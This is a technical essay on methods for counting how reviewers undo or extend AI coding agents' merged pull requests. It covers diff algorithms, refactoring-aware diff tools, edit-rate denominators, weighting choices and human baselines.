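Programmers already have a tool, diff3, that compares three files, usually to combine two people's changes to a common original. *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, by Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, classifies blocks of text by which versions agree. *diff3 Normal Format*, from the manual for GNU's widely used free version, explains that each block in the output starts with `====`, followed by the number of the file that differs from the other two, or by no number if all three differ.

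When diff3 compares the base, agent and merged versions in that order, it marks an undoing edit with `====2`, an extending edit with `====3` and an agent's change that the reviewer kept with `====1`. The manual's example, in GNU's *diff3 Hunks*, can be read as a small pull request. The first file contains the lines a, b, f, the second g, b, g, and the third a, b, h. On the first line, the agent changed a to g and the reviewer changed it back, so diff3 prints `====2`. On the last line, the agent changed f to g and the reviewer chose h instead, so diff3 prints a plain `====`.

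A plain `====` doesn't always mean a replacement. In the sign-up example where the agent wrote the email check and the logging call on adjacent lines, the base has neither line, the agent version has both and the merged version has one. All three differ, so diff3 would mark the block the same way as a replacement, although the reviewer only deleted one of the agent's lines. Blocks like this need a line-by-line count.

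Git's combined diff, a format designed for reviewing merges, can show the direction of each edit. It prints a column of signs for each earlier version, showing how the result differs from that version. With the base in the first column and the agent version in the second, any sign in the second column means the reviewer changed that line. If the first column is blank, the line matches the base again and the edit undoes the agent's change, whereas if both columns have a sign, the edit extends it.

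However, a combined diff includes only files that differ from every earlier version. If an agent changed a file nobody had asked it to touch and the reviewer restored the whole file, the merged version matches the base, so the diff omits the file. A researcher has to list such files separately because they are the clearest cases of undoing.

Three ordinary diffs can serve as a check, because they provide enough totals to recover both classes. Add up the added and deleted lines between base and agent, between agent and merged, and between base and merged. Then:

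```
undone   = (base-to-agent + agent-to-merged − base-to-merged) / 2
extended = (agent-to-merged + base-to-merged − base-to-agent) / 2
```

The first formula isolates undone lines because each one is counted when the agent changes it and again when the reviewer changes it back, but not in the comparison between base and merged. For the timeout, the three totals are 55, 51 and 32, which give 37 undone and 14 extended. Subtracting the two replaced pairs from each leaves the 35 and 12 in the table. The formulas also work for fully restored files, but they can give wrong counts if the three diffs match lines differently.

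### Deletions made by the agent

A high share of deletions in an agent's own diff doesn't mean that reviewers removed much of its work, because agents delete code too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Merged, Not Measured* that is easy to misread this way. They studied 1,262 fixes by six agents for slow or wasteful software, taken from a later release of AIDev that runs to 24 October 2025. For each fix, they calculated the deleted-line share, which is the number of deleted lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. A fix that rewrites code in place scores about 0.5, and one that only adds code scores 0.

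Merged fixes had a deleted-line share of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for rejected ones. The difference also appeared within each of the three agents with the most fixes (Copilot, Codex and Devin). In 50 of 74 projects with both merged and rejected fixes, the merged fixes had the higher share.

One Codex fix replaced separate random-number generators with a shared one, adding 32 lines and deleting 30. The developer who had run Codex merged it eight minutes after opening it. Another Codex fix set up caching, which stores results for reuse, by adding 48 lines and deleting 9. The project's owner closed it after four days without comment.

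These deletions are changes from the base to the agent's proposed version, so 0.26 is not the fraction of the agents' work that reviewers removed. It does suggest that agents delete enough existing code for reviewers to have some to restore, and raw counts are misleading when reviewers restore it.

Qi and colleagues also gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and hid the outcomes. The model judged that the rejected fix added more machinery, such as new caches and options, in 25 pairs and the merged fix in 9. This indirect evidence fits the suspicion that the worst overreach ends up among rejected pull requests. But the deleted-line share is a crude measure of overbuilding, since the merged fix had the higher share in only 24 of the 40 pairs. How often a project had merged earlier agent pull requests also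 predicted the outcome better than anything Qi and colleagues measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, and projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

Edits during review could explain part of the gap between merged and rejected fixes. Qi and colleagues warn that the last commit of a merged fix can include changes made in response to review. In the timeout example, the agent's own diff has 40 additions and 15 deletions, a deletion share of 0.27. If the reviewer only removed the 20 retry lines the agent had added, the deletion share in the final diff would rise to 0.43, even though the agent had deleted nothing more.

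This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap persisted among fixes that received no human comment. Among those, the share was 0.23 for merged and 0.13 for rejected Copilot fixes, and 0.32 for merged and 0.21 for rejected Codex fixes. Devin showed no clear difference, but only ten of its fixes in this group were merged. A reviewer can edit code without commenting, so a study of the agent's own habits should calculate the share from the agent version.

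## How diffs treat moved, renamed and rewritten code

To classify an edit as a deletion or an addition, a researcher has to match lines across versions. Git stores a snapshot of the project at each commit without recording how lines correspond, and computes the differences when someone requests a diff. The diff always converts one version into the other correctly, but it may not describe what the reviewer did, especially when they moved, renamed or rewrote code.

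### How a line diff finds changes

A line diff looks for a longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It treats those lines as unchanged, every other line in the old version as deleted, and every other line in the new version as added.

Suppose an agent submits this six-line file:

```
def is_empty(text):
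    return text == ""
def sign_up(email):
    if is_empty(email):
        return "Please enter an email address"
    return create_account(email)
```

The reviewer moves `is_empty` to the end and changes nothing else. The diff is:

```
-def is_empty(text):
-    return text == ""
 def sign_up(email):
     if is_empty(email):
         return "Please enter an email address"
     return create_account(email)
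+def is_empty(text):
+    return text == ""
```

The four lines of `sign_up` are the longest common subsequence. The two lines of `is_empty` aren't part of it, so the diff shows them as two deletions and two additions, even though the reviewer only moved code.

If the agent wrote the whole file, the three-version rule counts this as two undone lines and two extended ones. If the file was already in the project and the agent didn't change it, all four lines count as extended, so a reviewer who was only tidying up appears to have found the agent's work incomplete.

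Larger moves can obscure the real edits. If the reviewer in the timeout example had also moved 18 of the agent's lines to another file, the count of undone lines would rise from 35 to 53 and the count of extended lines from 12 to 30. The direction index would fall from 0.49 to 0.28.

When the agent moves code, a line diff can make a later extending edit look like an undoing one. Suppose the agent moves an old function into a new file, and the reviewer deletes it because the project no longer needs it. The deletion is an extending edit because the function was in both the base and agent versions. But a line diff treats the copy in the new file as code the agent wrote, so the deletion looks like an undoing edit. Researchers therefore need to look for moves between the base and agent versions as well as between the agent and merged versions.

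### Myers, patience and histogram

Two versions of a file can have several longest common subsequences. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) gives the smallest case, a file whose two lines swap places. A diff can keep either line and show the other as deleted and added, and both diffs are equally short.

Git has several algorithms for choosing which lines to keep. The default, Myers, looks for the shortest diff. Imagine a grid with the old version's lines along the top and the new version's lines down the side. Starting from the top left corner, a step to the right deletes an old line and a step down adds a new one, and each costs 1. Where the two lines are equal, a diagonal step keeps the line for free. The cost of reaching column x and row y is:

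```
cost(0, 0) = 0
cost(x, y) = cost(x−1, y−1)                         if old line x = new line y
cost(x, y) = 1 + min(cost(x−1, y), cost(x, y−1))    otherwise
```

The shortest diff is the path to the bottom right corner with the fewest deletions and additions. For the six-line file, that path has two deletions, two additions and four diagonal steps, which don't count as edits, so the total is 4. When a file has a very large number of changes, Git uses shortcuts that may produce a slightly longer diff, unless the user selects the `minimal` option.

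The patience algorithm starts with lines that occur exactly once in each version, such as function headers, and finds the longest common subsequence of those lines. It then repeats the process in the gaps between the matched lines, and uses Myers where it finds no unique lines. The idea is that unique lines matter more to a program's structure than blank lines and closing braces, which Myers can match with unrelated ones.

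The histogram algorithm looks for a run of consecutive lines that both versions share, favouring lines that occur rarely. It splits both versions at that run and repeats the search on either side. Glodny had to reconstruct the method from Git's source code because it was so thinly documented. He found that, contrary to others' claims, it was not simply an extension of the patience algorithm. He also constructed files in which changing a single line makes histogram mark the entire file as changed.

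The choice of diff algorithm can change which lines a reviewer appears to have edited. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) gives an example from a function that loads an icon in a microscopy program. A developer had inserted a check for a missing path above the line that looks up the icon's address, and rearranged the code below it. The Myers algorithm matched some of the braces and `return` statements, and showed the lookup line as deleted in one place and added in another, although it hadn't changed. The histogram algorithm kept the lookup line and showed the new check as a separate block. If an agent had written the lookup line and a reviewer had made the change, the Myers algorithm would have produced a false undoing edit and a false extending edit.

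Unique lines are not always the best ones to keep. Suppose a reviewer moves a call from inside two nested blocks to just after their closing braces. If the diff ignores indentation, Myers keeps the braces and shows the call as one deletion and one addition. Patience keeps the call, because it is unique, and shows two braces added above it and two deleted below.

Nugroho and colleagues compared two diff algorithms, Myers (the default) and histogram, on 14 Java projects. Depending on the project, the number of added or deleted lines differed in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, and the position of the changed lines differed in 2.8% to 13.9%. They then judged 377 changes by hand. Histogram described code changes better in 62.6% of files, and Myers did in 16.9%. None of the 52 earlier papers they surveyed had considered an algorithm other than the default.

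Histogram therefore looks like the better choice for studying review edits. Whichever algorithm a researcher picks, all three comparisons between versions should use it.

### Whitespace, renames and moved lines in Git

The simplest remedy is to ignore whitespace. If a reviewer puts 20 of the agent's lines inside an `if` statement, an ordinary diff shows 20 deletions and 20 additions as well as the new `if`, because all 20 lines are now indented further. With Git's `-w` option, the diff shows only the new `if`. The option is riskier in Python, where indentation determines which block a line belongs to. If a reviewer un-indents a `return` so that it always runs, the program's behavior changes, but the diff with `-w` is empty.

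Git can also recognise renamed files. It compares deleted files with added ones and, by default, treats a pair as a rename if the two are at least 50% similar. A 200-line file that a reviewer only moved to another folder then adds nothing to the line counts, instead of 200 deletions and 200 additions. If the reviewer also rewrote most of the file, the similarity may fall below 50%, and Git then counts every old line as deleted and every new line as added. Copy detection uses the same default threshold but is off unless the user turns it on. It normally looks for originals only among files that changed in the same diff.

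Rename detection doesn't help when a function moves within a file, or between two files that both still exist. For those cases, Git can colour moved lines differently from other deletions and additions. According to Git's *diff options*, the `plain` mode treats any line removed in one place and added in another as moved. The `zebra` mode requires a block of matching text with at least 20 letters and digits. This minimum leaves out uninteresting lines, such as a closing brace on its own, according to the commit that introduced it. The `is_empty` function has 24 letters and digits, so `zebra` would mark it as moved. Its second line has only 10 and would not be marked if it moved alone.

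A developer added the colouring of moved code to Git's *diff.c* so that reviewers could check that moved blocks were otherwise the same. If a reviewer moves a line and also renames a variable in it, the line won't match. Another setting lets Git ignore whitespace when looking for moves. Neither feature changes Git's totals of added and deleted lines, so a researcher has to subtract the moved lines separately.

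### Recognising blocks with small edits

*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based tool that can recognise a moved block even if some of its lines changed. The tool finds five kinds of edit to single lines (deleting, adding, updating, splitting and merging) and two kinds of edit to blocks (moving and copying).

BDiff starts from the added and deleted lines in an ordinary Git diff and lists every plausible match between them. Within a block, two lines can match if they are identical or their character similarity exceeds 0.6. A block needs at least two lines, not counting blank lines or those with only a brace, because single-line moves produce too many false matches. Many candidates overlap, so an optimisation algorithm chooses a compatible set, favouring long blocks, few extra edits, similar surroundings and short distances.

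Researchers tested BDiff on 3,000 cases with known answers, which they made by applying random edits to real Python, Java and XML files. BDiff correctly identified 95.3% of the edits on average, and every edit in 82.4% of the cases. It found only about 83% of block moves and copies, partly because files often contain several similar pieces of code.

The test favoured BDiff in two ways. The generator produced only the seven kinds of edit that BDiff can recognise, using the same settings, and edits that BDiff reported but nobody had made didn't lower the 95.3% score. In a separate test, ten raters scored the output of six tools from 1 to 6 on a sample of 300 real changes. BDiff averaged 5.73 and Git's default diff averaged 4.61.

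BDiff searches for moves within one file. If a reviewer moves an agent's helper function to a shared library file, which seems a common request during review, BDiff would still show a deletion in one file and an addition in another.

### Comparing syntax trees

Another approach is to compare the structure of the code rather than its text. A parser turns each version into a syntax tree, in which a file contains functions, a function contains statements, and a statement contains names, numbers and operators. GumTree, the best-known tool of this kind, looks for large identical pieces of the two trees, then works upwards and matches the parts that contain them. From these matches it produces four kinds of edit:

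| Operation | Example in the sign-up file |
|---|---|
| Insert | The reviewer adds a password check |
| Delete | The reviewer removes the logging call |
| Update | The reviewer changes the text of the error message |
| Move | The reviewer puts `is_empty` at the end |

A diff that compares syntax trees can count a moved function as a single edit instead of a deletion and an addition. It also usually ignores changes in line breaks or spacing, because they don't affect the tree.

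GumTree also relies on thresholds. Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus (2020) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* that it matches two parts of the tree if they share more than a set proportion of their contents, 0.5 by default. Another setting, 1,000 by default, determines whether GumTree runs another round of matching based on a part's size. Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus tried different settings on 100,000 pairs of Java files and got a shorter list of edits in up to 53% of cases. A study that separates deletions from additions should therefore report GumTree's settings, because they can change which edits it finds in the same code.

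Martinez and colleagues treat a shorter list of edits as better because it is easier to understand. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) disagree, giving examples where a short list misrepresents what the developer did. One common case is extracting a method, which means moving part of a long function into a new function and calling it from the old one. If most of the code moves, GumTree may match the old function with the new one because they have the most in common. It then shows the old function as renamed and the short function that remains as newly added. The direction count would then wrongly include an addition by a reviewer who had only split the agent's function in two.

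GumTree compares one pair of files at a time and allows each piece of code only one match. If a reviewer replaces three copies of the same code with a single function, at least two of the copies will look deleted or be matched with something unrelated. The reviewer did remove duplicate code, but counting the raw deletions overstates how much functionality was lost.

### Using what is known about refactoring

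Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by splitting, renaming or moving a function. RefactoringMiner, a tool for Java that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis extended to produce diffs, uses knowledge of the language to recognise these changes. If a call to a new function replaces part of an existing one, it looks for the missing code inside the new function. It also searches across files and can match several duplicates with the one function that replaced them.

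When two statements differ, RefactoringMiner matches them only if permitted substitutions, such as one variable name for another, make them identical. It doesn't use a similarity threshold.

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark from 800 bug fixes and 188 commits with refactoring to compare tools. They ran six tools, checked the results by hand, and corrected or added matches where the tools had failed. This took six person-months, and about 3% of the cases were debatable. The results below are for matching statements and declarations in the parts of the code that changed. Precision is the share of a tool's matches that were right, and recall is the share of the true matches that it found.

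| Commits | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Bug fixes | GumTree 3.0 (simple) | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Refactoring | RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Refactoring | GumTree 3.0 (simple) | 91.7% | 73.9% |

Most bug fixes were small changes inside one function, and every tool handled them well. In the refactoring commits, GumTree missed about a quarter of the true matches, many of which would appear as deletions paired with additions in a count of review edits. RefactoringMiner matched every statement correctly in 82.4% of the refactoring commits, compared with 6% to 15% for the other tools. On code that moved between files, it had 100% precision and 99.6% recall. GumTree reached about 90% precision and 97% recall after Alikhanifard and Tsantalis added a step that compares whole projects.

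RefactoringMiner's developers also built the benchmark, partly from the tool's own output, so the tool may do less well on other data. They included only refactoring commits that modified one or two files, and agents' pull requests can be much larger. The comparison still shows that a tool's accuracy on small fixes is a poor guide to how it will handle reorganised code.

### When a rewritten line is still the same line

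When a reviewer rewrites a line in place, the diff shows a deleted line and an added line, and it can be hard to tell whether the pair is one replacement or two separate edits.

One simple rule compares tokens, the names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks that make up a line:

```
similarity = 2 × shared tokens in the same order / total tokens in both lines
```

If the similarity reaches a chosen threshold, the pair counts as a replacement; otherwise, it counts as one deletion and one addition. This rule is an illustration rather than a standard, but line-tracking tools work in a similar way.

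In the earlier change from `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 10`, each line has three tokens and they share two, so the similarity is 2 × 2 / 6, or 0.67. In this example, the reviewer also deleted one line of logging that the agent had added. The table shows the result for two reasonable similarity thresholds.

| Threshold | The timeout edit | Undone | Extended | Replaced pairs | Direction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
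| 0.6 | Replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | Deletion and addition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The code and the reviewer's edits are the same in both rows. Short lines are especially sensitive, because changing one of three tokens lowers the similarity by a third.

A better threshold would not fix every error, because similar code can do different things. `create_user(account)` and `delete_user(account)` share three of their four tokens, for a similarity of 0.75, so changing one to the other would count as a replacement at either threshold even though they do opposite things. Code that does the same thing can also share few tokens, as when a reviewer replaces a hand-written email check with a library call that has hardly any tokens in common with it.

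BDiff's rule for updated lines takes the surroundings into account:

```
score = 0.6 × similarity of the two lines + 0.4 × similarity of their surroundings
```

The method compares the two lines character by character, and compares their surroundings using the four lines above and the four below. Similarity between the lines has a weight of 0.6 in the score, and similarity between their surroundings has a weight of 0.4. A pair that scores at least 0.5 is a candidate for an update. In the timeout example, 11 of the 12 characters match, so if the surroundings are unchanged, the score is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4, or 0.95.

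This rule solves the problem with short lines but can merge unrelated edits. Identical surroundings contribute 0.4, so the two lines need a similarity of only about 0.17 to be paired. A deleted logging call and an added password check in the same place could well pass, and the count would then include one replacement instead of an undoing edit and an extending edit. The default is better suited to reading diffs, where a wrong pairing does little harm, than to measuring the direction of edits.

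BDiff lets users change both the weights and the threshold. A study could calculate the direction index at two or three thresholds and report the range. If the index changes sign within that range, the result depends more on the choice of threshold than on the reviewers. A person could also label a sample of replaced pairs by whether the new line serves the same purpose as the old one, which would show how often pairs are misclassified at each threshold.

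### Following whole methods through review

A researcher can check whether each function or method the agent wrote still exists at the merge, instead of matching lines. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) did this for Python pull requests in AIDev in *What to Cut?*, identifying each method by its file path, class and name. They counted a method as the agent's if it was absent from the base but present when the agent opened the pull request. They counted it as deleted if it was then missing at the merge.

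A method is easy to follow when somebody changes the code inside it, because its file, class and name stay the same. But if a reviewer renames `is_empty` to `is_blank`, the merged code has no method called `is_empty`, so a simple comparison would show one deleted method and one new one.

To avoid this, Watanabe and colleagues used ActRef (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a tool that detects 15 types of refactoring in Python. ActRef takes GumTree's insertions, deletions, moves and updates and checks them against a rule for each type of refactoring. For example, an update to a method's name indicates a rename. To detect code moved between files, ActRef compares the leftover deletions in one file with the leftover insertions in others.

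Watanabe and colleagues ran ActRef on every successive pair of revisions, not just the first and last. If one commit renames `is_empty` to `is_blank` and the next moves `is_blank` to `validation.py`, ActRef can detect the rename in one step and the move in the next, and the researcher updates the method's identity each time. If only the first and last revisions were compared, ActRef would have to recognise a method whose name and file had both changed, and possibly its contents too.

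Watanabe and colleagues cite a precision of 78% and a recall of 91% for ActRef. Those figures cover only the five types of refactoring that a rival tool, PyRef, also supports. Over all 15 types, ActRef reached 80% and 92%, but the accuracy varied a great deal by type:

| Refactoring | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a method | 90% | 98% |
| Move a method | 79% | 84% |
| Extract a method from another | 56% | 84% |
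| Inline a method into its caller | 34% | 79% |

The test data contained 1,914 refactorings from 136 Python projects. Wang and colleagues combined two earlier datasets, then added refactorings found by ActRef and competing tools. If both ActRef and PyRef reported a refactoring, the researchers accepted it without checking it by hand. Any refactoring missed by the earlier datasets and all the tools would be absent from the data, so the true recall may be lower.

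Low recall inflates the counts of deletions and additions, while low precision reduces them. If ActRef misses a move, the method's removal from its old location becomes a false deletion, and its appearance at the new location usually becomes a false addition by the reviewer. At 84% recall, ActRef would miss 16 of every 100 moved methods. There is no false addition if the method moved to a file outside the analysis, or if the study counts only deletions, as Watanabe and colleagues did. In those cases a missed move adds only a false deletion, which makes the agent look more prone to overreach.

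If ActRef reports a move that never happened, it can hide a real deletion. When a reviewer deletes one of the agent's methods and writes an unrelated one that looks similar, treating them as the same method removes both an undoing edit and an extending edit from the count. At 79% precision, about 21 of every 100 reported moves would be wrong, although not all of them would involve a method the reviewer had deleted.

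ActRef's published accuracy was measured on other commits, so it is unknown which error is more common in agents' pull requests. Only 2.6% of the agents' methods disappeared before the merge, so a fairly small number of missed moves could account for a noticeable part of that figure. Checking every apparent deletion by hand would be feasible, with 323 methods in the whole study. Some of the reported moves are also worth checking, because they may be deletions that ActRef misreported.

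Researchers need to decide separately how to count inlining, in which a reviewer copies the body of an agent's helper function into the code that calls it and then deletes the helper. This edit removes a function but keeps its behavior, so it should count as a deletion in a study of unnecessary structure but not in a study of unrequested features.

### Tokens, lines, hunks or methods

The unit of counting determines how much weight each edit gets. If a reviewer deletes an eight-line logging method and its only call elsewhere in the file, the edit counts as nine lines, two hunks or one method. Changing the timeout from 30 to 10 affects one token, one line and one hunk, and removes no methods. Renaming a variable can change forty lines, although the reviewer made only one decision.

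| Unit | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Shows exactly which part of a line changed, and ignores line breaks | Gives a long name change many times the weight of a small deletion elsewhere, and common symbols match by accident |
| Line | Works in any language, and fits the three-version rule directly | Counts moves and rewrites as deletions plus additions, and depends on formatting |
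| Hunk | Comes closer to one decision by the reviewer, so long edits don't dominate | Can contain edits in both directions, and its boundaries depend on the diff algorithm |
| Method | Survives changes to the code inside it, and usually has a recognisable purpose | Misses edits within a method and code outside methods, and needs a tool for each language |

Lines are probably the best main unit, because every project has them and the three-version rule applies to them directly. Moved lines should have their own class, separate from undone and extended lines, unless the reviewer moved code back to where it was before the agent moved it, which counts as undoing. The number of methods is a useful second measure, because renaming or reformatting can change hundreds of lines without removing any methods. If the line count suggests overreach and the method count doesn't, the most likely explanations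 are that reviewers trimmed code inside the agent's methods or that the line diff counted rewrites as deletions. Reading a few dozen of the edits should be enough to tell which.

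## Turning edit counts into comparable rates

A reviewer can undo far more lines in a thousand-line pull request than in a ten-line one, so raw counts of undone and extended lines partly measure how much each agent writes. To compare agents, a researcher has to choose what to divide the counts by and how much weight to give each pull request, and either choice can change the result.

### Three rates and their denominators

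```
undo rate      = undone lines / lines the agent changed
extension rate = extended lines / lines in the merged change
edited share   = merged pull requests with any such edit / all merged pull requests
```

The lines the agent changed are those it added or deleted between the base and agent versions. The merged change is the difference between the base and merged versions. In the earlier timeout example, the agent changed 55 lines and the reviewer undid 35 of them, so the undo rate is 64%. The merged change has 32 lines, 12 of which came from extending edits, so the extension rate is 38%. The two replaced pairs belong in a separate rate.

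The undo rate measures how much of the agent's work the reviewer reversed, and the extension rate measures how much of the finished change the reviewer supplied. The edited share, calculated separately for undoing and extending, measures how often reviewers make any edits of that kind, but it counts a one-line deletion the same as a thousand-line one.

Watanabe and colleagues divided both the lines added and the lines deleted during review by the total number of lines added and deleted in the initial pull request. They couldn't divide additions by initial additions and deletions by initial deletions because some pull requests start with no additions or no deletions.

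The undo rate can't exceed 100%, because a reviewer can only undo what the agent did. Dividing added lines by the agent's lines gives an extension rate with no upper limit, because a reviewer can add any amount of code. Watanabe and colleagues measured all later changes against the first submission, and the median for revised human pull requests was 121.1%. Dividing by the merged change keeps the rate at or below 100% but compresses large values. Adding 10 lines to a 10-line change gives 50%, adding 90 gives 90%, and adding 990 gives 99%.

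Undoing lines also raises the extension rate, because it shrinks the merged change. If the reviewer in the timeout example had left the 35 undone lines as the agent wrote them, the merged change would have 67 lines, and the same 12 extended lines would be 18% of it. Equal undo and extension rates therefore don't mean that the agent did too much and too little in equal measure. It is safer to compare each rate with the same rate for another agent, or for people.

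### A precedent from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have long divided corrections by length. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the translation edit rate, or TER:

```
TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations
```

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of words to another place. A shift counts as one edit however long the run is, so moved text is not counted as a deletion plus an addition. In the human-targeted version, HTER, a person first corrects the system's output until it is fluent and has the right meaning. HTER then counts the edits needed to turn the output into that corrected text.

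On 100 sentences translated from Arabic by two systems, HTER averaged 33.5 edits per 100 words: 14.6 substitutions, 10.5 deletions, 4.9 shifts and 3.5 insertions. Deletions were three times as common as insertions, which the total alone would not show.

Snover and colleagues kept the corrected text out of the denominator because annotators could have lowered a system's score by writing longer corrections. The extension rate lacks this protection because its denominator, the merged change, includes whatever the reviewer added. Few pull requests have an independent reference solution to use instead, which is another reason to publish the raw counts.

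The annotators were also coached to make as few edits as possible, and their average scores still ranged from 29.9 to 36.4. Code reviewers don't get this coaching and may rewrite code because they prefer their own version. Even for translation, *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) cautions that edit distances are an imperfect measure of the work of correcting a text.

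### Pull requests that nobody edited

Reviewers leave most merged agent pull requests alone. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers, the most active fifth, modified 28.3% of the 1,060 they had accepted, and other developers modified 23.5% of 5,759. (The paper's methods section gives a much higher total, 4,339 modified pull requests rather than the 1,653 in its results, and doesn't explain the difference.)

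If about three-quarters of pull requests have no edits, the median undo rate is zero, and it would still be zero if reviewers edited 49% of them. The mean over all pull requests would reflect that change, but it can be the same for many small edits as for a few large ones. The simplest solution is to report the share of pull requests that were edited, then the size of the edits in those pull requests. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) similarly grouped translated segments into those with no edits, some edits, and more than five edits.

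A study shouldn't count pull requests with an unknown history, such as those overwritten by a force-push, as unedited.

Means and medians differ even among edited pull requests. Suppose ten reviewers undo 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 170 lines. The median is 3 and the mean is 20, although no reviewer undid close to 20 lines. Cynthia and colleagues found this pattern in real edits. The median numbers of lines that developers added and deleted were small, but the mean percentage of lines added was 40.4% for other developers and 55.4% for core developers. The paper doesn't define what these are percentages of, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies. A study of review edits should give the median, the mean and a high percentile, such as the 90th.

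### Weighting lines or pull requests equally

One large edit can also determine the direction of a pooled count. Here are three invented pull requests:

| Pull request | Lines the agent changed | Undone | Extended | Lines in the merged change | Direction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 12 | 30 | −0.71 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | −1.00 |
| **All lines pooled** | **430** | **202** | **72** | **300** | **0.47** |
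| **Average of the three** | | | | | **−0.37** |

Pooling the lines gives an undo rate of 47% and an extension rate of 24%, which suggests that reviewers mostly undid the agent's work. Averaging the three pull requests' rates with equal weight gives 20% and 37%, which suggests that they mostly extended it.

Both calculations are correct. The pooled figure describes the average line, and 93% of the lines the agent changed are in A. It is useful for estimating how much discarded code an agent produces. The equally weighted figure describes the average pull request, so it is more useful to somebody who wants to know what usually happens when they give the agent a task. A study should report both, along with the share of lines that come from the largest pull request.

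### Evidence from code after merging

Research on merged code shows how much these choices can matter. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the lines that 2,794 pull requests from AIDev had added to 215 projects, and recorded when somebody next changed or deleted each line. The researchers had to make the same decisions about weights and files, though their results aren't evidence of overreach or underreach because they measured changes after merging, not review edits.

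The comparison between agents and people uses a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which surviving agent lines get modified divided by the rate for human lines in the same project. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer. The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request was weighted equally. It was 0.91 when every line was weighted equally, but that estimate's interval of 0.69 to 1.20 is compatible with no difference.

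In November 2026, the same researchers published a re-analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), that varied nine such choices. Devin's results were especially unstable. Its hazard ratio relative to human code across all the projects was 0.90 when each line counted equally, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each hunk did. The main cause was one pull request of 36,537 lines, which held 41.7% of Devin's lines and which people had barely changed since. Leaving it out raised the line-based ratio to 1.42.

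Sampling lines from each pull request, a common way to save computing time, also raised Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.29 because it removed most of the lines in the largest pull requests.

The choices mattered less for the other four agents as a group. In 42 of the 44 combinations that Rahman and colleagues tried, the ratio was below 1, though often not by a statistically significant amount. Researchers studying review edits can't know in advance whether their result will be that stable or as sensitive to these choices as Devin's, so they should try several weightings.

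The re-analysis also shows that a large number of lines can give false confidence. Treating every line as independent gave an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 for Devin's line-based ratio. The interval widened to 0.43 to 1.89 after accounting for the same commits often modifying many lines in a project. Review edits are probably clustered in the same way, since one strict maintainer can account for most of the edits in a project, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole projects rather than lines.

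### Generated and third-party files

Some files in a repository contain vendored code, which is third-party code copied into the project, or generated code, which is the output of a tool. Updating or rebuilding one of these files can change thousands of lines at once.

Rahman and colleagues report that including vendored and generated files raised the share of human lines that somebody later modified from 30.1% to 50.3% when every line was weighted equally, while the agents' share stayed at about 23%. The re-analysis found that 96% of the vendored and generated lines came from human pull requests, and most of them from one bundled file. When pull requests were weighted equally, the human share rose only from 34.5% to 34.8%.

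Files such as build output could make an agent look much worse than it is in a study of review edits. Suppose an agent changes 20 lines of source code and also commits 4,000 lines of build output, and the reviewer removes only the build output. The undo rate is 99.5%, but it would be zero without the build output. Ignoring those 4,000 lines entirely would hide a real mistake, but counting each line would treat one mistake as 4,000. A reasonable compromise is to leave such files out of the line rates and still count the pull request as one that a reviewer partly undid.

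Rahman and colleagues identified these files by folder names in their paths, such as `vendor`, `node_modules` and `dist`. The re-analysis found another 4,102 generated lines that these rules had missed, so checking the largest files in a dataset by hand is worthwhile.

### Why people's pull requests are needed as a baseline

If reviewers undo 10% of an agent's lines, we need to know how much of their colleagues' code they undo to tell whether that is high. If they also undo 10% of that code, the figure reflects how the project reviews code rather than how well the agent kept to its assignment.

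Edit rates have to be compared within projects because they vary so much between projects. In the survival data for `wandb/weave`, people or agents later modified 17.2% of the lines written by agents other than Devin and 93.2% of the lines written by humans. In `lyqht/mini-qr`, they modified 73.3% of the agent lines and 1.3% of the human lines. An agent used more in one kind of project could look careful or careless because of the project rather than the agent.

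Watanabe and colleagues matched each agent pull request with a human one by the same author in the same repository, from as close a period as they could find. They had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough matches, and still dropped 176 of their 743 agent pull requests for lack of one. Those 176 may well include some from projects where people have handed most of their work to agents.

Pull requests matched by repository and author can still involve different tasks. In a sample of merged pull requests from the matched data, 18.8% of agents' pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of people's, and 24.9% involved refactoring, compared with 14.9% of people's. If reviewers tend to extend tests and trim refactoring, for example, agents' rates would differ from people's even if both did each task the same way. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same repository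 and type of task, their hazard ratio changed only from 0.83 to 0.87, so the mix of tasks explained little of that result. It might explain more of a difference in review edits.

A study should also compare pull requests of similar size, because whether agents' or people's are larger evidently depends on the sample. Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude Code's pull requests initially added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for people's. But *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which covers five agents, found that people's pull requests were larger and more variable.

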